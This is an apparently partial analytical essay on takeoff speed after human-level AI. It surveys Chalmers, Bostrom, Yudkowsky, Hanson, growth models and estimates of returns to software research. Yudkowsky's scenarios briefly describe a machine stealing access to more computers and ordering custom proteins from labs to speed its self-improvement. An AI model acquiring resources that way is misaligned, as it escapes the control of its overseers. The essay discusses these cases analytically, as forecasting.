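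Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and the abilities of whole societies have grown too. Hanson argued that this ordinary growth would produce superintelligence given enough time, so the conclusion needed no special argument about machines. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time limit, which was a matter of centuries. At three points a decade, three centuries would add 90 points, which might give people greater-than-human intelligence by today's standards but would not put them as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He also thought Hanson had given no reason to expect culture to make up the difference in that time.

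Chalmers is right about the Flynn effect, but his answer makes his conclusion depend on the time limit, which is the least supported part of his case. His answer requires only that machines outpace a trend that would take many centuries. A takeoff lasting fifty years would do that, so his answer doesn't support a takeoff lasting days.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each system must exceed the last by at least δ. This is logically correct, but someone still has to show that a next step that large will always be possible, and that depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers himself called the thesis the key issue, admitted that he had no knockdown argument for it, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

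Chalmers's second answer to McDermott doesn't depend on the thesis. Even if machines could not become much more intelligent than people, they might run much faster and exist in much larger numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. This is a good reply to someone who thinks intelligence is close to its ceiling. But the example assumes a speed-up of about 160 million times, so it isn't evidence that machines will become fast. Much of the Manhattan Project also consisted of building reactors and separating isotopes, which faster thinking would not have compressed into a second.

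Physical time matters again in Chalmers's reply to critics who stressed the body and culture. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and others doubted that information-processing alone could produce intelligence. Heylighen suggested that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion until it leveled off, because values develop only in a rich environment. Chalmers replied that engineers could give AI systems robotic bodies and surround them with other intelligent systems. That would answer the objection to AI being possible, but it might also slow AI's improvement, because a robot that learns by handling real objects or dealing with people can learn only as fast as the objects move and the people respond. A sufficiently accurate simulated environment might avoid the delay, but Chalmers notes that it could take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

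At a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience parodied Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". People have trained teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, especially since the brain limits what a pupil can learn. AI design may well avoid both problems, but the reasons for thinking so must come from facts about AI, because the parody has the same logical form as Good's argument.

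### Effort and difficulty

The proportionality thesis concerns how much each generation improves. To estimate speed, we also need to know how much work an improvement takes and how quickly machines can do it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses this as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power rises tenfold while recalcitrance doubles, progress becomes five times as fast. If recalcitrance rises twentyfold instead, progress slows to half its earlier speed.

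Bostrom thinks the effort going into improving an AI system could rise steeply after what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort available for the next gain. Whether progress accelerates as a result depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

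Bostrom's ratio is useful for organizing a disagreement about takeoff speed but cannot settle it. He defines recalcitrance by how little a system improves for a given amount of effort, so the equation is true however the takeoff goes. If progress were slow, he could say that recalcitrance had been high. The ratio can forecast takeoff speed only if someone first estimates recalcitrance from evidence other than that speed.

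Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes nearly the same problem in terms of investment. A machine can use its intellectual work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then allow it to do more intellectual work. Yudkowsky calls the gain from this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

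In a reactor, each neutron can cause fissions that release more neutrons. The average number that result from one neutron is k, and the reaction grows when k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from the later decay of fission products instead of directly from fission, and the reaction could not grow until they were released. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been about 1,200 times as fast with the same return on each neutron.

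Yudkowsky says that he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy, and uranium obviously can't redesign itself. For machines, he describes three possibilities, which differ in the size of the return and in how long it takes to arrive:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain costs exponentially more work, so a million copies of John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. The machines might not be worth building, and life would go on mostly as before.
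- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's intellectual work, and growth speeds up over a period in which people have some chance to react.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. A machine improves by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing access to more computers, without having to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

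Yudkowsky favors the last of these, and part of his evidence comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which counts against the idea that each gain in intelligence must be exponentially harder than the last. He admits that this version is "incredibly oversimplified". Even if the inference is sound, it concerns the size of the returns. Evolution took millions of years to make these changes, so it provides no estimate of how long a machine's gains would take.

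The waiting time depends on what the machine needs from the outside world. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine uses up the improvements it can make with existing computers, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which can return custom proteins in 72 hours. One order would hardly slow it down, but a hundred orders, each dependent on the results of the last, would take 300 days. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a case with far less waiting, in which better software sustains the whole loop on a constant amount of hardware. Whether that could happen depends largely on the returns to software research, which researchers have tried to estimate.

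### Hanson's case for a spread-out transition

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether generally intelligent AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, known as "foom". They debated again in person in 2011, and a later book collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky thought one system could pull far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected AI to improve through many contributions from many places, as most technologies do.

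Yudkowsky later attributed the reasoning behind "intelligence combustion" roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and its growth over recent decades has been roughly exponential. There is no obvious reason for that pattern to change if machines replace some of those agents. Any one AI system would also be tiny compared with an economy of billions of people. It would depend on that economy for most of the advances in its own field, so it would have trouble getting far ahead of rivals who could use the same advances.

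Yudkowsky replies that agriculture, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use the results to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or change how their neurons work. A machine, he argues, could do the equivalent of all three. If those were the changes that mattered most, the growth of human economies would be a poor guide to what the machine could do.

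This is a fair objection to extrapolating from history, but it doesn't show that the new kind of reinvestment would produce large gains. The disagreement partly depends on what the first self-improving system should be compared with. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI and that a new system can do the work of 1,000 of them. The addition is negligible compared with the world's seven billion people, but it increases the effort in AI research by 10 percent, and a hundred copies would multiply that effort by eleven. Yudkowsky's comparison with AI researchers is better if AI progress comes mainly from their ideas. Hanson's comparison with the whole world is better if progress depends heavily on chips, electricity, data and customers, because the extra research effort would soon be limited by the rest of the economy.

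Yudkowsky's scenario also requires the leading system to keep its improvements to itself. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives the usual reasoning that a system that improves itself also gets better at improving itself, so its advantage over rivals compounds. But if rivals could copy, buy or rediscover each improvement, their gains would compound too, and there could be a fast takeoff without a clear leader.

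Yudkowsky cites a 1998 forecast by Hanson that the world economy would come to double every one to twelve months, so Hanson's position does not imply a slow takeoff in any ordinary sense. At the fastest of those rates, output would grow more than 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree at least as much about where the growth would happen as about how fast it would be. Hanson also gives the threshold itself less importance. In his 2012 reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he objects that their concerns depend little on how artificial our descendants will be.

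### Speed beyond a prediction horizon

Vinge drew a different conclusion, that people could not predict what would happen after superhuman minds arrived. The Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, also used this idea. According to IEET (2009), that year's organizers compared the singularity to an "event horizon" because once strong AI or enhanced human minds exist, today's models of the future "may cease to give reliable answers".

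Chalmers describes a loose sense of "singularity" in which ever-faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. Because speed causes the unpredictability in this sense, we can't infer a fast future from an unpredictable one. The organizers say only that models "may" fail, which is a weaker claim than Vinge's. But if our models become less reliable, we should become less confident in every forecast of speed, including forecasts of a fast takeoff.

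Even if we accept a prediction horizon, we may be able to predict something about how quickly superhuman minds would act without predicting what they would do. A person who can't guess a chess program's next move may still know that it will come within a second, because they know the program's time limit. Similarly, we could infer from computer hardware that an AI+ system would think much faster than a person. The laws of physics would also still apply, so no signal would travel faster than light, and a factory of a known type couldn't produce more than a certain number of chips a day.

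From facts like these, we can infer what is possible, or how quickly a machine would finish a task it had begun. To forecast the time from AI+ to superintelligence, we would also need to know whether the first AI+ systems would work on successors. Chalmers thinks they might choose not to, perhaps because they would be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was not in their interests. Vinge said we cannot foresee such decisions by minds smarter than ours. If the prediction horizon begins at AI+, we may therefore still be able to forecast how long it will take to get from human-level AI to the first superhuman system. But anyone who predicts a fast takeoff beyond that point has to claim to know something about what superhuman minds will want.

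## When would self-improvement speed up without limit?

Self-improvement could speed up without limit if each round took half as long as the last. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that AI programs running on the newest computers do the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one year, the two after that in six months, and so on. These ever-shorter steps add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the essay's opening lines, in which speed doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the programs experience them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the same toy model to a 1985 paper by Ray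 Solomonoff, an early AI researcher.

The sum is correct, but it depends on several unstated premises. One is that research speeds up in exact proportion to computers, which would be false if the programs ever had to wait for a factory or an experiment. Another is that the thousandth doubling takes no more work than the first. A third is that no other input to research, such as chips, electricity or money, ever runs short.

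Yudkowsky spelled out most of these premises in a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined running the whole economy on its own chips, including engineers, customers and investors, with robots that speed up at the same rate. If y is the number of subjective years of research so far and computers have speed e^y, then dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), so computer speed is 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at date C. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to explain what a strong feedback loop is.

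For contrast, Yudkowsky considered Intel's engineers, who use computers but do not run on them. He guessed that giving them computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time of chips from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. A reader replied that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge of Intel, but his distinction doesn't depend on the figure. A technology can contribute to its own improvement without speeding it up much.

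Rising difficulty can change the outcome even if AI does all the research. In the table, each doubling takes more work than the last, but everything else in the 1996 series stays the same.

| Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite after 8 years |
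| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth keeps slowing |

If the work doubles each time, faster researchers only keep pace with the harder problems, and progress looks like ordinary Moore's law. Ord notes that chipmakers have needed more and more labor and capital to keep Moore's law going. A minimum time for each step would also keep the series from reaching infinity, however easy the research was.

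### One equation and three outcomes

A single equation covers all four rows of that table:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the level of technology, X′ is how fast it rises, g sets the initial pace, and the exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly the present level affects further progress. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as technology improves. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and X becomes infinite at a finite date. The four rows correspond to φ of 2, about 1.4, 1 and about 0.4.

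In the next table, each case starts at X = 1 with g = 0.1 a year, so all three initially grow at 10 percent a year.

| Years elapsed | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 40 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 45 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

After ten years, the curves are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, even though one of them is heading to infinity. Early data therefore give a poor estimate of φ.

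The date when X becomes infinite also depends on g. If φ is above 1 and X starts at 1, X becomes infinite after 1/(g(φ − 1)) years. With φ = 1.2, that is 5 years if g is 1, 50 years if g is 0.1, and 500 years if g is 0.01.

Some economists have ruled out values of φ above 1 in advance. Sandberg quotes a paper that counts a model of knowledge as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and was never zero at a finite date in the past. The first rule excludes φ above 1 and the second excludes φ below 1, which leaves exponential growth. This result follows from the choice of which equations to admit, not from measurements of how knowledge grows. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold forever to be useful, since a hyperbola could be a good fit for several decades before something else took over.

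### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Solomonoff's 1985 paper also contains a more detailed model, which starts when machines reach roughly human ability at science and industry. Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Society spends R a year on AI, so the community grows at the rate

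C′ = Rx

The community in turn makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that the doubling time of x is inversely proportional to C, or

(ln x)′ = AC

Sandberg sets A at 0.1733, so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when the community is at its original size. Combining the two equations gives C′ = R + A(C² − 1)/2, and the squared term makes C infinite at a finite date. Solving the equation gives about 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. (Sandberg prints slightly longer times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years.)

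Spending matters little in this model. With R = 1, the first year's budget buys about as much AI as the whole existing community, and with R = 0.01 it buys 1 percent as much. This hundredfold cut delays the infinite date by less than a factor of five, because computing keeps getting cheaper until even a small budget buys a great deal.

Solomonoff's model assumes that twice as many researchers always halve the doubling time, however advanced computing already is. If doubling their number sped up progress by a smaller constant factor, C would still become infinite. C would stay finite only if further improvements became hard enough to find. The model, like the 1996 series, assumes that this difficulty stays constant, so it doesn't test that premise.

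The roboticist Hans Moravec tried weaker premises in an exchange with Kurzweil and Vinge. He first supposed that a stock of knowledge X gives computers a speed of e^X. If people working at a constant rate add all the knowledge, X grows steadily and computer speed follows Moore's law. If computers add all of it, X grows at the rate X′ = e^X, the equation Yudkowsky later used. If both contribute, X′ = 1 + e^X.

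In the mixed case, progress looks normal until quite late. If Moore's law means a doubling every two years, computers are less than 1 percent ahead of the old trend fourteen years before the singularity and about 55 percent ahead three years before it. This model therefore predicts a long record of steady exponential improvement, but we would see the same record if computers never contributed to research.

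Moravec came to think that e^X was far too optimistic, so he looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. He found that X never reaches infinity if X′ = X(1 + ln X), but does if the logarithm is squared. Kurzweil preferred the version without the square. He argued that the value of a network with n users grows only as the logarithm of n for each user, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord reports that Kurzweil also found it "hard to explain" how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

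Growth of this kind is doubly exponential, meaning the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil's model of technological history also grows this way, but Sandberg points out that this is because it assumes computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge also brought more resources, as it presumably would, the model would have a literal singularity.

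### Two types of growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones first circulated in 2017, distinguishes two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Type I can happen if machines do all the work of making goods but do not speed up research. Machines then produce more machines, and each improvement in technology raises the rate at which they multiply. If technology improves at a steady exponential rate, economic growth gets faster forever. Type II can happen if machines also do the research, so that better technology speeds up technological progress, and if the returns are strong enough.

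Ord gives a general test for telling the types apart when the rate of progress depends only on the current level of technology. The time each small gain takes is its size divided by the rate of progress at that level. Growth reaches a literal singularity exactly when these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total. In the equation X′ = gX^φ, growth is exponential when φ is 1 and reaches a literal singularity for any φ above 1, so researchers who use it can easily treat "faster than exponential" and "infinite at a finite date" as the same thing. Ord argues that the gap between them is much wider than the equation suggests, because each round of a real loop takes time, and growth can't become infinite unless that time shrinks towards zero.

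Type I growth can be much faster than hyperbolic growth for almost the whole period, although it sounds milder. For example, the doubly exponential curve X′ = 0.1X(1 + ln X) starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year, as does the hyperbolic φ = 1.2 curve above. After thirty years, the doubly exponential curve has reached about 190 million and the hyperbolic one 98. The hyperbolic curve catches up only in the last millisecond before year 50.

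### Fits to human history

Human population grew faster than exponentially for most of recorded history. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in the journal *Science* that fitted the estimates they had for the past two thousand years:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The formula gives an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, the date called "Doomsday" in the paper's title. It gives 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and roughly 205 billion for the start of 2026. The world had about 8.3 billion people in 2026 and was growing by less than 1 percent a year. According to Sandberg, population stopped following the hyperbola around 1970.

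In 1993, Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the earlier pattern. He assumed that more people produce more inventions, and that better technology allows more people to live at a subsistence income. If technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, then population grows in proportion to its square (φ = 2). Kremer found that over the last million years, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population size.

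The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more inventors. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its revenue on more machine researchers. But the added inventors in Kremer's data were people, so we can't use the data to estimate how much a larger population of machine researchers would discover.

Other researchers have fitted economic output instead of population. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, adds random shocks to a hyperbolic model and fits it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The shocks can bring forward or delay the date at which modeled output becomes infinite, and the median date is 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, though he did not expect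 output to become infinite. Growth in recent decades has also been surprisingly slow compared with the model's predictions, which is some evidence that a single equation doesn't describe the whole period.

Hanson fitted much the same history with three exponential modes, which correspond to hunting, farming and industry. According to Sandberg, he found that they describe two million years of world output better than a hyperbolic curve does. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first mode, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Each change of mode took less time than one doubling in the previous mode.

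In Hanson's account, growth does not accelerate without limit, but it would change abruptly if another growth mode began. The last two changes of mode made growth about 250 and 140 times as fast. A similar jump would cut the economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to between one and three weeks, and the change would take less than about six years. Hanson's estimate is based on only two earlier jumps and, like Roodman's fit, on guesses about the output of ancient economies.

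The rival fits give curves of different shapes, but both allow for very fast growth this century. Neither can show that AI would cause that growth, because almost none of the data come from a time when machines did research.

### Returns to software research

Whether AI self-improvement speeds up without limit depends on which is stronger, "the drag of diminishing returns or the push of recursive self-improvement" (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, World Commerce Review). Researchers have mostly tried to measure this balance for software, since better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the chips it already has.

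The usual measure of returns to research is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, more than enough to double the effort again. If r is 0.8, software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and each round falls further short of doubling the effort.

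When the researchers are software running on a fixed stock of chips, φ is above 1 exactly when r is. Both depend on λ, which measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The value of λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of one another's work. Since r is λ/β and Ord's version of the equation has φ = 1 + λ − β, both r and φ are above 1 when λ is greater than β.

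To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency in a field by the growth rate of the effort that produced it. Eth and Davidson did this for several fields in the Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion, and Davidson and Houlden published another Forethought estimate in 2025. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, studied computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill published estimates for language models and computer vision with Epoch in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compiles these figures and adds a new one.

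The last column below is calculated from the φ equation. It assumes that AI researchers take three months to double software efficiency the first time, that they never duplicate work (λ = 1) and that nothing else slows progress. Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | About 5 years |
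| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | About 25 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | About 19 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | About 17 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | About 10 months |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None given | 1–4 | About 7 to 30 months |

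Most of the central estimates of r are a little above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. Being slightly above the threshold makes little difference to speed. The ten doublings take 30 months at exactly r = 1 and 25 months at 1.07. The chess estimate implies improvement that slows over time, but it still gives a thousandfold improvement in about five years. The uncertainty about r matters much more, since the ten doublings take less than eight months at the top of Davidson and Houlden's range and more than four thousand years at the bottom.

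Davidson and Houlden combined their estimate with others in a simulation. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but was unlikely to compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

These calculations treat better software as equivalent to more researchers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because nothing in it makes the researchers more intelligent. If they also became more intelligent, the loop could be stronger than r indicates. Tadepalli instead objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace a leading AI researcher. Similarly, more copies of a weak system might never be able to do some of the tasks that research requires.

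Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks without adding labor. In his model, a software intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from data by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. He attributes 46 percent of the trend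 to better software and the rest to more computing power.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, the second only barely. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it was in 80 percent of draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving contributes more to the uncertainty in the outcome than uncertainty about all his other inputs combined.

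### Compute and other bottlenecks

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power, or compute, that AI researchers run on. AI companies also need compute to train new models and test ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its released models.

More researchers will help much less if experiments limit progress. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and experimental compute start out equally important. If the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited researchers using today's chips could at most double the research effort. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no such cap, because researchers can find ways to manage with fewer experiments.

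In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute at AI companies. Depending on how they modeled frontier experiments, they found that researchers and compute replace each other either readily or hardly at all. Past data are of limited help because staff and chips have both grown roughly two- to threefold a year, so it is hard to tell how much progress there would have been if only one had grown.

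Training compute could also limit self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that new algorithms have brought larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would soon stop helping a company that didn't add chips. But companies may have developed such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year, and researchers with a fixed supply might look for different algorithms.

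Even with plenty of compute, a million AI researchers may not be able to work on the same problem at once. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try changes, test them and try again, and some of those steps must follow others. The usual growth models have no such limit, so in those models enough researchers can produce any rate of progress.

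Trammell adds a variable for the tools that let many researchers work in parallel, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, an explosion happens as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. In this model, r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Trammell does not estimate which case is most realistic, and notes that researchers have barely studied the question.

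### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI is already close to the threshold. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback at all and others only for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential progress, as two of the paper's authors explain in a note (METR, 2026). They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much narrower meaning than Good's.

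Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The returns to research are estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is estimated at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The middle quantity, how much one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, is almost unknown, but the condition holds if it is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

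Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the true gain is smaller, because the figure is the engineers' own estimate and research also depends on inputs other than labor.

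The result is sensitive to both numbers. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average about 19 percent a point, above the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, so an average over the whole period may understate it. The threshold could also be wrong, because the estimates of algorithmic progress they cite range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. With their other figures unchanged, the lowest estimate would raise the threshold to about 42 percent and the highest would lower it to about 7 percent. METR calls the calculation "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

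Other evidence is also mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find AI increasingly useful. But in an experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first and then made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. METR estimated that human work on the same problem cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, though The Decoder reports that METR considers the figure very uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and leaves the rest.

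If AI improves only some parts of the work, the result may be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. The acceleration could also be limited to tasks that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. AI research might then speed up dramatically while the rest of the economy changed little, and Christiano's measure of takeoff would not register it.

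A loop that is too weak on its own may still become self-sustaining with help from the economy. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add together. On their rough figures, the software loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. But they expect the larger economic loops to be slower, since a company can install a better algorithm much faster than it can build a chip factory or a power station.

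## What follows about takeoff speed if the singularity is defined by limits?

A limit determines where growth must stop or start to slow, but a process can reach the same limit in one year or in a thousand. The Extropians and the forecaster Theodore Modis tie the singularity to the moment when growth is fastest. Kurzweil ties it to the date when machine intelligence reaches a set amount. It could also be defined as the moment when computing reaches its physical limit.

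### The moment of fastest growth

*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, an edited copy of the original, defines the singularity as the time when progress is "most rapid". It argues that progress speeds up at first because a technology such as agriculture allows a larger population, which discovers the next technology sooner. In its account, progress must later slow down as it approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light, so there must be a fastest point. The FAQ calls this point the singularity because it comes only once in human history, but that doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint about why it should matter.

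The FAQ uses a different argument to date the singularity. It puts the "near edge" at about 2035, based on a forecast of when computers with the raw power of a brain will cost no more than hiring an engineer. The total brainpower of people and machines would then start to rise steeply. But the forecast doesn't establish when that rise would be fastest, which could be in 2036 or in 2135.

Modis describes this kind of growth with the logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve. Growth on it is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, so it is slow at the start, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end:

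X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the midpoint and α sets how steep the curve is. Sandberg writes the same rule for knowledge as X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is everything there is to know.

Defining the singularity as the midpoint doesn't determine α, so its value has to come from evidence. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/α years, which is 44 years if α is 0.1 a year and a little over five months if α is 10 a year. Both curves have a moment of fastest growth, so both have a singularity by this definition.

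"Fastest" here also refers to the amount added each year. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate is highest at the start and has halved by the midpoint. The quantity at the midpoint is M/2, half its limit, so it can never double again. Anyone who places human-level AI at the midpoint therefore assumes that machines will always have less than twice as much of whatever the curve measures as they have at human level.

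Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, used S-curves to argue against Kurzweil. He claimed that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that the ceiling is usually close. By his calculation, an S-curve differs from the matching exponential by 15 percent once it reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, which leaves room for about a sevenfold increase. He placed the "knee", where growth begins to seriously affect society, at 7 percent of the ceiling in the history of American oil production. He concluded that a process already changing society has at most about a 14-fold increase left, or fewer than four doublings. Modis reports that Kurzweil agrees exponential trends will become S-curves but expects this only after the singularity.

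One of Modis's examples has held up poorly. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before leveling off by the late 2020s, and he cited Intel's then-forthcoming Poulson processor as evidence for the S-curve. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100, a different kind of chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. Transistor counts will still stop growing eventually, but it is hard to predict the ceiling from the early part of a curve.

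In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) also applies the logistic curve to history as a whole. He lists 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and assumes that they are equally important and that the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time before the next. He then fits the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic process. The fitted curve peaks between his dates for the Internet (1995) and AI (2023), and it puts the next two milestones around 2050 and 2085.

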